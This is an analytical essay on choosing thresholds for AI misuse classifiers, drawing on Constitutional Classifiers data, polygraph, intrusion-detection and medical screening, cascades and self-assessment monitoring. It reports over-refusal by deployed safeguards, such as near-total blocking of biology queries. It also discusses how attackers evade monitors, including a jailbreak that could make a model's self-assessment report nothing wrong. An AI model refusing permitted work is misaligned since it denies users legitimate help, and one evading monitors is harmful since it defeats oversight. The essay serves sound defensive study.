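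A developer could instead cap the share of harmful items that the classifier misses, then minimize false flags. Tong and colleagues take this approach to cancer diagnosis because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. A developer needs at least 59 held-out harmful examples to show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier misses no more than 5 percent of harmful items. Collecting that many is feasible even for rare harms. But the guarantee covers only harmful items like those examples, so it weakens as attackers adapt.

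If one threshold can't satisfy limits on both error rates, the classifier can leave some items undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops a method that limits each error rate separately among the items the classifier does decide. Limiting only the combined error rate would not be enough, because that rate mostly reflects errors on harmless items when harm is rare.

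### Flagging what reviewers can read

If people must check every flagged conversation, the threshold may depend on how many they can review. A team that can read 5,000 of the service's 10 million daily conversations would set the threshold so that the classifier flags the top 0.05 percent. Harmful and harmless conversations each take one place in the queue, so the team finds the most harm by reviewing the conversations most likely to be harmful. The classifier's scores only need to rank conversations well. When harm is rare, most of the queue is harmless, so limiting the number of flags is almost the same as capping the false positive rate.

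The weakness is that the size of the team need not match the amount of harm. If an organised campaign produced 10,000 harmful conversations in a day, the team would miss at least half of them. On a quiet day, it would read many conversations that are almost certainly harmless.

The cost rule can also help determine how large the review team should be. If the last conversation in the queue has a 1 percent chance of being harmful and costs $2 to review, finding one more harmful conversation costs at least $200. Adding reviewers is worthwhile if missing a harmful conversation costs clearly more than that.

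| Rule | What the developer needs | If harm becomes 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | Error costs, prevalence and accurate probabilities | The required likelihood ratio rises about a hundredfold |
| Cap the false positive rate | A limit and enough harmless examples | The threshold stays the same and precision falls, by up to a hundredfold |
| Match reviewers' capacity | The number of items reviewers can read | The threshold hardly moves and precision falls, by up to a hundredfold |

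### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's published refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers range from 44 percent of traffic to less than 0.05 percent, partly because its researchers set the thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues designed the first prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mainly to withstand paid attackers. It refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, a rate they called impractically high.

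An improved version with the same purpose refused about 1.74 percent. It also let fewer of the recorded attacks through, so the drop in refusals did not come at the expense of detection. The researchers had reset the thresholds and added many more kinds of harmless examples to the training data. But the attackers had designed those attacks against the earlier system, so the comparison may favor the new one.

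For a version that covers only chemical weapons, the researchers described how they chose the thresholds. The system has separate input and output classifiers, each with its own threshold. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while the whole system stayed within three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, false positives could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the model without classifiers. (WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.)
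- On single-turn WildChat queries, the false positive rate could be at most 5 percent.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, false positives could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with several caps. It would favour a pair of thresholds that caught 95 percent of attacks and stayed within all three caps over one that caught 98 percent but added 0.7 points on multi-turn conversations. The warning from Tong and colleagues also applies, because choosing the best of many pairs on one sample favours pairs whose false positive rate happened to be low in that sample.

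On 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, the chosen thresholds raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. If those were 19 independent extra refusals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, or about 23,000 to 59,000 extra refusals per 10 million conversations.

Anthropic described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, which does not mean that the classifiers had no effect. Adding classifiers to a model can only add refusals, so estimating how many they add is more useful than testing whether they add any.

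Cunningham and colleagues later used a single target, setting each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat. They applied this target to three systems, but in the cascade they applied it to the second stage alone. The table includes these systems and the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, whose rate was measured while it ran silently for a month. The last column is calculated assuming that 1 item in 100,000 is harmful and that the system catches every one.

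| System | Refusals in real traffic | Refusals per 10 million | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | about 44% | 4,400,000 | 0.002% |
| Improved version | 1.74% | 174,000 | 0.06% |
| Chemical weapons version | 0.38% extra | 38,000 | 0.3% |
| Input and output classifiers, 0.1% target | 0.073% | 7,300 | 1.4% |
| Exchange classifier, 0.1% target | 0.038% | 3,800 | 2.6% |
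| Two-stage cascade, 0.1% target | 0.036% | 3,600 | 2.8% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.050% | 5,000 | 2.0% |

The refusal rates of the three systems with the 0.1 percent target were 27 to 64 percent lower on real traffic than on WildChat. Their users probably asked about borderline subjects less often than WildChat users did. Despite the shared target, the systems' production refusal rates differed by a factor of two, so classifiers with the same refusal rate on a benchmark may have different rates in production.

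Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent may not be due to the newer designs. The older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073 percent once the researchers set its threshold to meet the WildChat target. The 0.38 and 0.05 percent figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier system covered different harms and its rate counts conversations, while the final rate counts queries. If each query has an independent 0.05 percent chance of refusal, a ten-query conversation has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one refusal.

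It is also unclear whether the final system is more secure than the cascade before it. Attackers found 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system and 5 in 569,000 on the cascade. The final system refuses about 40 percent more traffic, and the counts are too small to rule out chance.

### What a flag rate reveals

As noted earlier, a classifier can't correctly flag more harmful items than there are. The last column of the table follows from this limit:

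precision ≤ prevalence / flag rate

If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 0.05 percent of all exchanges, its precision is at most 2 percent, and it is 1.8 percent if the classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful exchanges.

The flag rate also limits the false positive rate. The classifier's false flags are at most all of its flags, and at least its flags minus every harmful item in the traffic. This gives

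(flag rate − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence) ≤ FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence)

The flag rate gets closer to the false positive rate as harmful content becomes rarer. In this example, the false positive rate must be between 0.049 and 0.050 percent. If harmful content were as common as 1 in 2,500, the false positive rate could be between 0.01 and 0.05 percent.

A developer can therefore cap the false positive rate on live traffic without labelling anything, by keeping the flag rate below the cap. With millions of exchanges a day, the flag rate gives a far more precise estimate of the false positive rate than a benchmark can, and it reflects the system's actual users. It doesn't show how much harm the classifier misses.

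A precision of 2 percent, which means 49 false refusals for each correct one, may be acceptable if a flag only stops one reply and the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The first prototype's rate would mean at least 44,000 false refusals for each correct one.

### Who sets the costs

The company that runs the model usually decides how bad each kind of error is. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It uses the term "safety margin" for content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely benign. It consulted experts inside and outside the company before narrowing this margin in August 2026. The users whose queries are blocked and the people whom a weapon might harm have no direct say in the threshold.

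A company can also make false positives less harmful by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic does with biology queries. If a false positive then does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the required likelihood ratio also falls to a tenth, so the company can justify a lower threshold.

A classifier that triggers rarely on average can still affect some users far more than others. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

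People who accept the same formula can still choose very different thresholds for very severe and very rare harms. Suppose a false refusal costs $1, an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and 1 conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with one. If a missed attempt has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a pandemic, a miss costs $10,000 on average. The classifier should flag items with a likelihood ratio above 100, or a score above 0.99 after training on evenly split data. If the chance is 1 in a million, a miss costs $10 million on average and the threshold falls to a ratio of 0.1, or a score of 0.09. The classifier would then flag even some conversations that look more like harmless training examples than harmful ones, which in biology could mean blocking almost everything.

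No test set can settle this disagreement, because nobody has observed enough such attempts to estimate the chance. Uncertainty about prevalence makes it worse. When harm is rare, the required likelihood ratio is approximately

C_FP / (prevalence × C_FN)

The denominator of the required ratio is the average harm per item if the service had no classifier. If the prevalence and the harm from a miss are each uncertain by a factor of 100, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

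There is a good argument for capping the false positive rate when the harm is extreme, because outsiders can check that rate, while the cost assigned to a miss may be little more than a guess. But a cap chosen for users' convenience stays the same when the harm becomes worse or more likely. A sensible compromise is to set a cap, calculate the cost ratios it implies across the plausible range of prevalence, and ask whether anyone would defend them. If a cap implies that missing a serious weapons attempt is only 50 times as bad as refusing a student's question, the cap allows too few false positives.

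### Separate thresholds and when to reset them

Harms differ in both cost and prevalence, so each category needs its own threshold. The table applies the cost rule to three made-up cases.

| Category | Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false flags | Corrected probability needed | Score needed after evenly split training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1 in 100 | 5 | 17% | 0.95 |
| Scams | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 2% | 0.95 |
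| Weapons | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.91 |

The raw scores are nearly the same, but the corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A developer who used a single corrected probability as the threshold for all three would either miss nearly all weapons requests or flag a lot of ordinary conversation as harassment.

False positives also add up when each category has its own limit. A service that allows a false positive rate of 0.1 percent in each of thirteen categories could wrongly flag up to 1.3 percent of harmless items. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem with their two classifiers by applying each limit to the whole system.

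Thresholds can also differ between users. Anthropic offers more permissive biology safeguards to life science professionals who pass a verification programme. Misuse is presumably rarer in this group and false flags do more harm, and both are reasons for a higher threshold.

A developer has to reset a threshold when anything it depends on changes. A new classifier or a new underlying model can change the scale of the scores. A change in prevalence moves the threshold under the cost rule, but not under a cap. A more capable model makes a miss more harmful, because it can give an attacker more help. For this reason, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

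Retraining can improve the tradeoff between false positives and missed harmful content, while moving a threshold only selects a different point on it. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology margin, it rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology queries went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether detection fell or by how much.

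Between resets, the flag rate is an easy daily check. At 5,000 flags a day, chance moves the count by about 70, or 1.4 percent, if flags are independent. Real traffic varies more because users send related requests and usage changes at weekends. A lasting change of 10 percent is still a good reason to label some of the new flags and check whether the harmless traffic has changed or misuse has increased.

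## What medical and security screening learned about rare targets

Psychologists, security agencies and doctors set thresholds for rare targets long before AI companies did, and they faced the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The security cases are closest to AI misuse, because spies and hackers try to hide. Medicine has done more to make positive results trustworthy, but it has advantages that content classifiers often lack.

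### Personality tests, polygraphs and intrusion alarms

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test used to help decide on patients' diagnosis and treatment is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 army recruits will break down in training, and a test flags 60 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. It flags 30 recruits correctly and 190 wrongly, and it misses 20. That is 210 mistakes, compared with 50 from predicting that nobody will break down.

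Compared with flagging nobody, each correct flag removes one mistake and each false flag adds one. The test therefore makes fewer mistakes than flagging nobody only if its precision is above 50 percent. This standard is too strict when a miss is much worse than a false flag, but it helps identify tests that look accurate until they are compared with flagging nobody.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, applies similar arithmetic to the lie detector tests that the Department of Energy was using to screen employees for espionage. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test with an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supported.

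| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Precision | Spies among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 of 8,394 |
| High | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 of 9,959 |

At the high threshold, the test is right about more than 99.5 percent of employees, but it makes 47 mistakes, while declaring everyone loyal would make only 10. Passing the test is also very weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

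The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees. It noted that doctors only occasionally use imperfect tests to look for very rare conditions, and that when they do, either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph had no better follow-up test. The committee advised agencies that kept using polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, and never to act against an employee because of it.

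Real accuracy was probably well below 0.90. All 57 studies behind the committee's estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which the participants had far less at stake than a spy does. An AI developer that estimates a classifier's detection rate from staged attacks could overestimate it in the same way.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how low the false alarm rate must be for software that looks for hackers. He used the example of a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each, so the prevalence is about 1 in 50,000.

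| False alarm rate | Share of intrusions detected | Precision of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |

Axelsson put the highest acceptable false alarm rate at about 1 in 100,000. Research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Several of the detectors with published results had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to the required rate.

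Axelsson advised comparing false alarms with the number of expected intrusions instead of the number of harmless events. If a day's records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day for two intrusions. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would write more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. The problem also gets worse for a chatbot that gains millions of ordinary users.

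By this standard, even the best AI safeguards flag a lot. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system refuses 0.05 percent of queries, or 50 in 100,000. A service can tolerate that rate because software handles each refusal, whereas Axelsson's security officer had to investigate every alarm.

### Three HIV tests instead of two

Doctors often check a doubtful positive with a different test, as they do for HIV. A false HIV diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong drugs, so the World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99 percent of positive diagnoses to be correct. According to WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), before 2019 it recommended diagnosing HIV after two consecutive reactive (positive) tests in countries where more than 5 percent of people had the virus, and after three elsewhere. In 2019, it recommended three everywhere.

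The success of earlier testing prompted the change. An estimated 86 percent of people with HIV had already received a diagnosis by 2023, so positivity, the share of people tested who have HIV, had dropped below 5 percent in most programmes. The tests were as good as before, but a positive result had become less reliable. A safety team that closes the worst accounts can likewise expect its flags to become less reliable.

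According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, WHO requires each test to have a sensitivity of at least 99 percent and a specificity of at least 98 percent. At those minimum values, a reactive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. If the tests make their errors independently, every further reactive result multiplies the odds by 49.5 again:

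odds of infection after k reactive tests = prior odds × 49.5^k

| Consecutive reactive tests | Precision if 5% are infected | Precision if 0.5% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 20% |
| Two | 99.2% | 92% |
| Three | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Two tests meet the 99 percent precision standard when 5 percent of the people tested are infected, but not when 0.5 percent are. The modelling that WHO relies on gives similar results. After two tests, precision is 99.1 percent at the higher infection rate and 91.2 percent at the lower one. After three tests, it is at least 99.8 percent.

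The third test costs little because few people need it. In the model, testing 100,000 people at a positivity of 0.5 percent takes about 102,000 first tests, 4,440 second tests and 542 third tests. Adding the third test to the two-test programme cuts false diagnoses from about 48 to 1 and raises the total cost by about $400, or roughly $8.50 for each false diagnosis avoided. It also increases the number of infected people missed from about five to six.

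All of this assumes that the tests err independently, meaning that among people with the same infection status, an error on one test does not make an error on the next more likely. Real tests do not fully meet this condition. *A Commitment to HIV Diagnostic Accuracy* lists user error, manufacturing faults and cross-reacting antibodies as causes of false results, and a single cause can affect more than one test. *The Cost of Not Retesting* therefore assumes that a second test has about a 20 percent chance of repeating the first test's false positive, instead of the 2 percent that independence would give. That change lowers precision after two tests from 92 to about 55 percent at a positivity of 0.5 percent.

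Field data also suggest that tests share some errors. *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* describes a household survey of 204,930 people. The first test was reactive for 5,103 of them, and the second was reactive for 2,886 of those. WHO cites a precision of 94 percent for two tests in Nigerian survey data with the same prevalence, 1.4 percent. Together, these figures imply that the second test was also reactive for about 7 percent of the first test's false positives.

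WHO recommends that countries run a verification study before they buy tests, to find three products that share as few false reactions as possible. It also recommends retesting people before treatment starts, with a different health worker and ideally at a different site, because a mislabelled sample would invalidate all three test results.

WHO advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. With a tiebreaker, two reactive results out of three are enough for a diagnosis. If the tests are independent and each has a 2 percent false positive rate, this produces about 100 times as many false diagnoses as requiring all three to be reactive. In one study that WHO cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positives.

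AI developers could easily copy the verification study. Suppose two classifiers each have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and a developer runs both on a million ordinary conversations. If their errors are independent, both will flag only about one of the same harmless conversations. If reviewers read the conversations that both flagged and find 200 harmless ones, the second classifier is repeating a fifth of the first one's roughly 1,000 errors. Classifiers that share training prompts or an underlying language model probably make many of the same errors.

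### Breast screening and the outcomes that matter

In 1968, WHO published J. M. G. Wilson and G. Jungner's ten criteria for screening programmes. Only two concern the test. Others require an accepted treatment and an agreed policy on whom to treat. A programme can therefore use an accurate test and still not be worth running, because finding a disease helps only if it leads to something useful.

Most women recalled for further tests after a mammogram don't have cancer, even though breast cancer is much more common among screened women than the rarest kinds of AI misuse are among conversations. *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (NHS England, 2026) reports that England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers. That is about 9 per 1,000, or 90 times the rate of a harm found in 1 of 10,000 conversations.

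The table compares Swedish figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), German figures from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), and Dutch figures from *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*.

| Programme | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Precision of recall |
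|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, two radiologists | 19.4 | 5.0 | 26% |
| Sweden, with AI support | 20.9 | 6.4 | 30% |
| Netherlands | 23.3 | 6.4 | 27% |
| Germany, with and without AI | 41.9 | 6.2 | 15% |

Recall is one of several screening stages. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, radiologists discussed 118 at a consensus conference, recalled 42 and took biopsies from 10, of whom 6 had cancer. Precision was about 5 percent at the conference, 15 percent at recall and 60 percent at biopsy, so the women who underwent the most invasive step were also the most likely to have cancer.

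The Swedish figures come from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images. Hernström and colleagues found that screening with AI support detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, without a significant rise in false positives.

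The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse, but it doesn't establish that it was better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, from 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support to 0.70 fewer.

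Sensitivity looks more impressive, at 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without. These percentages match the cancers found by screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers should have fallen by about 76 if all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next round.

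Chance may explain part of this gap, and some of the extra cancers might otherwise have come to light only years later. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they are real cancers that would never have harmed the patient. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in detection rate, precision and sensitivity, though treating it does only harm. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint. A larger English trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years will assess whether AI improves early detection (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

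Content classifiers can overdiagnose too. A student who asks a chatbot about nerve agents out of curiosity may break its rules, and a reviewer may correctly confirm the flag, although no harm would have followed. If the developer counts confirmed flags as attacks prevented, it will overstate what the classifier achieves. For common harms such as scams, a platform could randomly assign groups of users to different thresholds and compare how much money people lose, but nobody can count the biological weapons attacks that a classifier prevented.

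Screening programmes also have to count the harm that follow-up does to healthy people, which accumulates over repeated rounds. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts American recall rates at 10 to 12 percent per round and reports that about half of women get at least one false positive within ten years. False positives can also accumulate for someone who uses a chatbot every day, and a per-conversation rate can obscure this.

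### Screening people at higher risk

Screening people who are more likely to have the disease can raise a programme's precision even if the test stays the same. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, and about 30 percent of recalls were correct. If 1 woman in 1,000 had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 5 percent. The error rates might well change, however, because of the spectrum effect. Programmes invite women by age partly to raise precision.

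The ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to select women who had negative mammograms but a high predicted risk, and offered some of them an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan.

But higher prevalence doesn't guarantee higher precision. In the AI-supported group that Eisemann and colleagues studied, radiologists found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women at first screenings and 6.2 at later ones. They also recalled 95 women per 1,000 at first screenings and only 26 at later ones, so precision rose from 10 percent at first screenings to 24 percent at later ones. A likely reason is that radiologists have no earlier images to compare at a first screening. An account's history could similarly help a safety team see whether an alarming request fits years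 of ordinary laboratory work.

Choosing a high-risk group is harder for an AI service. Accounts with confirmed violations are a sensible choice, but a person can leave that group by opening a new account. The topic of a conversation is a poor indicator of risk. For example, chemists write a lot of text that looks dangerous, but this doesn't make them more likely to misuse a chatbot.

### Explaining a positive result

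Axelsson notes that people who hear how accurate a test is tend to ignore how rare the disease is, so they overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive has it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends presenting such results as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one starting group. In experiments, he and his colleagues found that people get the right answer much more often in this format, since they only have to compare two counts.

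Based on the Swedish breast screening results, doctors recall 21 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support, and 6 of those 21 have cancer. Of the other 979, one or two will be diagnosed with cancer before the next screening.

This practice needs little change for safety classifiers. A review tool could show next to each flag that, for example, 9 of the last 1,000 conversations with similar scores were harmful. The developer needs labels only for flagged conversations to calculate this figure, and reviewers already create those labels.

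### What medicine has that content classifiers lack

Medicine can usually check a screening result against a reference standard, a more accurate test that settles the diagnosis. For breast cancer that test is a biopsy, and laboratories rechecked the positive results from the Nigerian HIV survey. The National Research Council found no equivalent for polygraphs. Field studies often had no independent way to establish who was lying, and no agency had clear and stable criteria for what counted as a violation.

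Whether a content classifier's decisions can be checked against a reference standard depends on the harm. An expert can usually tell whether an image is abusive by looking at it, because the image itself is the harm. A chemist can judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work, but not whether the person asking for it intends to use it. When the target is intent, the service, like the agencies that use polygraphs, may have no better test to turn to. A second classifier or reviewer judges the same text and may be misled by the same things.

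Unlike patients, spies try to defeat the test, and the National Research Council found that countermeasures can work under some laboratory conditions. Axelsson noted that attackers can study a commercial detector and vary their methods. In the largest evaluation available at the time, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

Attackers weaken the case for copying the HIV strategy of requiring several positive results. Three independent tests that each detect 99 percent of infections still detect 97 percent when all three must be positive. But an attacker has to evade only one of three classifiers. If a disguise cuts one classifier's detection rate to 30 percent, the sequence catches at most 30 percent of those attempts, however good the other two are. An attacker can also try repeatedly, whereas a woman has a mammogram every year or two. Requiring several positive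 results therefore makes more sense before closing an account, where a mistake does lasting damage, than before stopping a single reply.

Security screening may deter violations, a benefit medical screening doesn't have. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably discouraged some violations and prompted some confessions because people believed they worked. It also warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. A visible classifier might similarly discourage casual misuse but make a company too confident.

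Consent is the advantage of medical screening that is hardest for an AI service to reproduce. WHO includes it among its five principles for HIV testing, and about 29 percent of the women aged 50 to 70 whom England invites for breast screening don't take up the offer. An AI service can't let users opt out of its classifiers, because people planning misuse would be the first to do so. A woman who risks a false alarm from a mammogram may also have her life saved by it, whereas a chatbot user who is falsely flagged is burdened to protect someone else. A 15 percent chance that a recalled person has the disease is easier to defend when the people recalled chose to take the test, so a company that screens everyone has more reason to keep the consequences of a flag mild.

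## Reviewing flags: staged checks and human reviewers

A service that screens every conversation flags far more of them than people can read. Companies therefore recheck flagged conversations with a stronger classifier and send only some of those still flagged to human reviewers. How well this works depends on whether the stages make different mistakes and on how well reviewers perform when most of what they read is harmless.

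### How a second stage raises precision

In one day, the classifier in the running example flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, along with 99,990 harmless ones. Suppose a second classifier checks every flagged conversation and keeps the flag on 95 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9 percent to 46 percent.

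The harmless conversations that reach the second stage aren't typical, because the first stage picked them for looking harmful. If the same features mislead the second classifier, it may flag 20 percent of them instead of 1 percent, and precision would then reach only about 4 percent.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% | – |
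| After the first stage | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the second, errors independent | 855 | 1,000 | 46% | 85.5% |
| After the second, errors shared | 855 | 20,000 | 4.1% | 85.5% |

As with repeated HIV tests, the benefit of the second stage depends on how much the two stages' mistakes overlap, and testing the second classifier on its own would not reveal that. A developer can measure the overlap with little effort by running the second classifier on 500 of the first one's flags and having reviewers read the ones it also flags. They would find about 5 false flags if the errors are independent and about 100 if the errors are shared as in the table.

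A stage that uses different information is more likely to make different mistakes. In the search of contractors' chats that The Next Web reported, Anthropic set aside 1,135 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts because of who had written them. No classifier could have learned who the writers were from the text alone.

The second classifier also needs its own prior correction. Harmful conversations make up 0.9 percent of its input, so a model trained on evenly split data needs a log-odds shift of −4.7, not −9.2. This shift is accurate only if the harmless conversations reaching the second classifier look like ordinary ones, which they don't. Calibrating the second classifier on conversations flagged by the first is safer.

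### Why the first stage limits recall

The second stage cannot recover the 100 harmful conversations that the first one missed. The obvious remedy is to lower the first stage's threshold, since a first-stage flag has almost no effect on the user. Suppose the first stage passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, or 550,000 conversations, including 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the second stage still keeps 95 percent of the harmful conversations, the system catches 931 instead of 855. But to keep precision at 46 percent, the second stage can now retain only about 0.2 percent of the harmless ones it receives.

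Shared misses hurt a cascade less than shared false positives do. If the second classifier would miss only harmful conversations that the first has already missed, it adds no further misses, and the system still catches 900.

In their study of low-cost monitors, Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think this happens because the two stages make uncorrelated errors, so a weak first stage with a low threshold removes many conversations that the strong classifier would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly. They also warn that this result comes from a fixed test set. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the weak model also avoids the strong one.

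The same study suggests having the first stage sort items into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and pass on only the unsure ones. When harm is rare, this would save little, because almost no items would be definitely harmful.

### Cascades in use

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares its cascade to passing a request up to a manager instead of turning the user away. The first version sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the later one, which uses a probe, sent about 5.5 percent. After both stages, the later version flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, so it stopped roughly 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had sent to the second stage.

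The savings follow from a simple formula. If f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage, the average cost per item is

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. With f at 10 percent, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 percent of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe uses almost no compute, so the escalation rate f determines almost the whole total. With f at 5.5 percent, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was, which is also in line with their figures.

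The probe's errors are also more independent. The researchers compared how classifiers ranked about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, and the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. But those exchanges were all attempts to get harmful information, so the comparison is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false positives. The probe had the higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests.

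Instead of discarding the probe's score after the first stage, the later system combines it with the second classifier's score:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe's log-odds + 0.45 × classifier's log-odds

A weighted average of the two models' scores works well for ranking, but it is not a calibrated probability. Suppose both models learned from evenly split data, are calibrated on it, and err independently. If each gives an exchange a score of 0.99, adding their log-odds, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 0.9999. The weighted average is still 0.99, so the combined score has to be calibrated again before anyone reads it as a probability of harm.

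In OpenAI's cascade, small, fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to assess. The reasoning model sometimes runs after the user has received a reply, which avoids a delay but means it can only limit harm already under way. Its judgments also aren't reliable enough to serve as a reference standard. In a test that required applying several policies at once and getting all of them right, OpenAI's internal reasoning model succeeded on 52.2 percent of items. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its openly released reasoning models at classifying content.

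### Self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic described a check that needs no separate model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judges each conversation right after it responds. Following a short added instruction, it gives the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2 percent.

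At a false positive rate of 1 percent, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not true recall. Harmful conversations that both miss are not counted, and those that only self-assessment catches are counted as false positives. The researchers report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, so some of the conversations counted as false positives may well be harmful.

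A 1 percent false positive rate would also produce about 100,000 false flags a day on the example service, far too many for people to read.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets the model to help with a harmful request may also get it to report that nothing was wrong. A separate classifier is at least isolated from that prompt. This is a serious concern about deliberate attacks, but it is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because self-assessment can make different mistakes from the company's other classifiers and still share some with the model it assesses.

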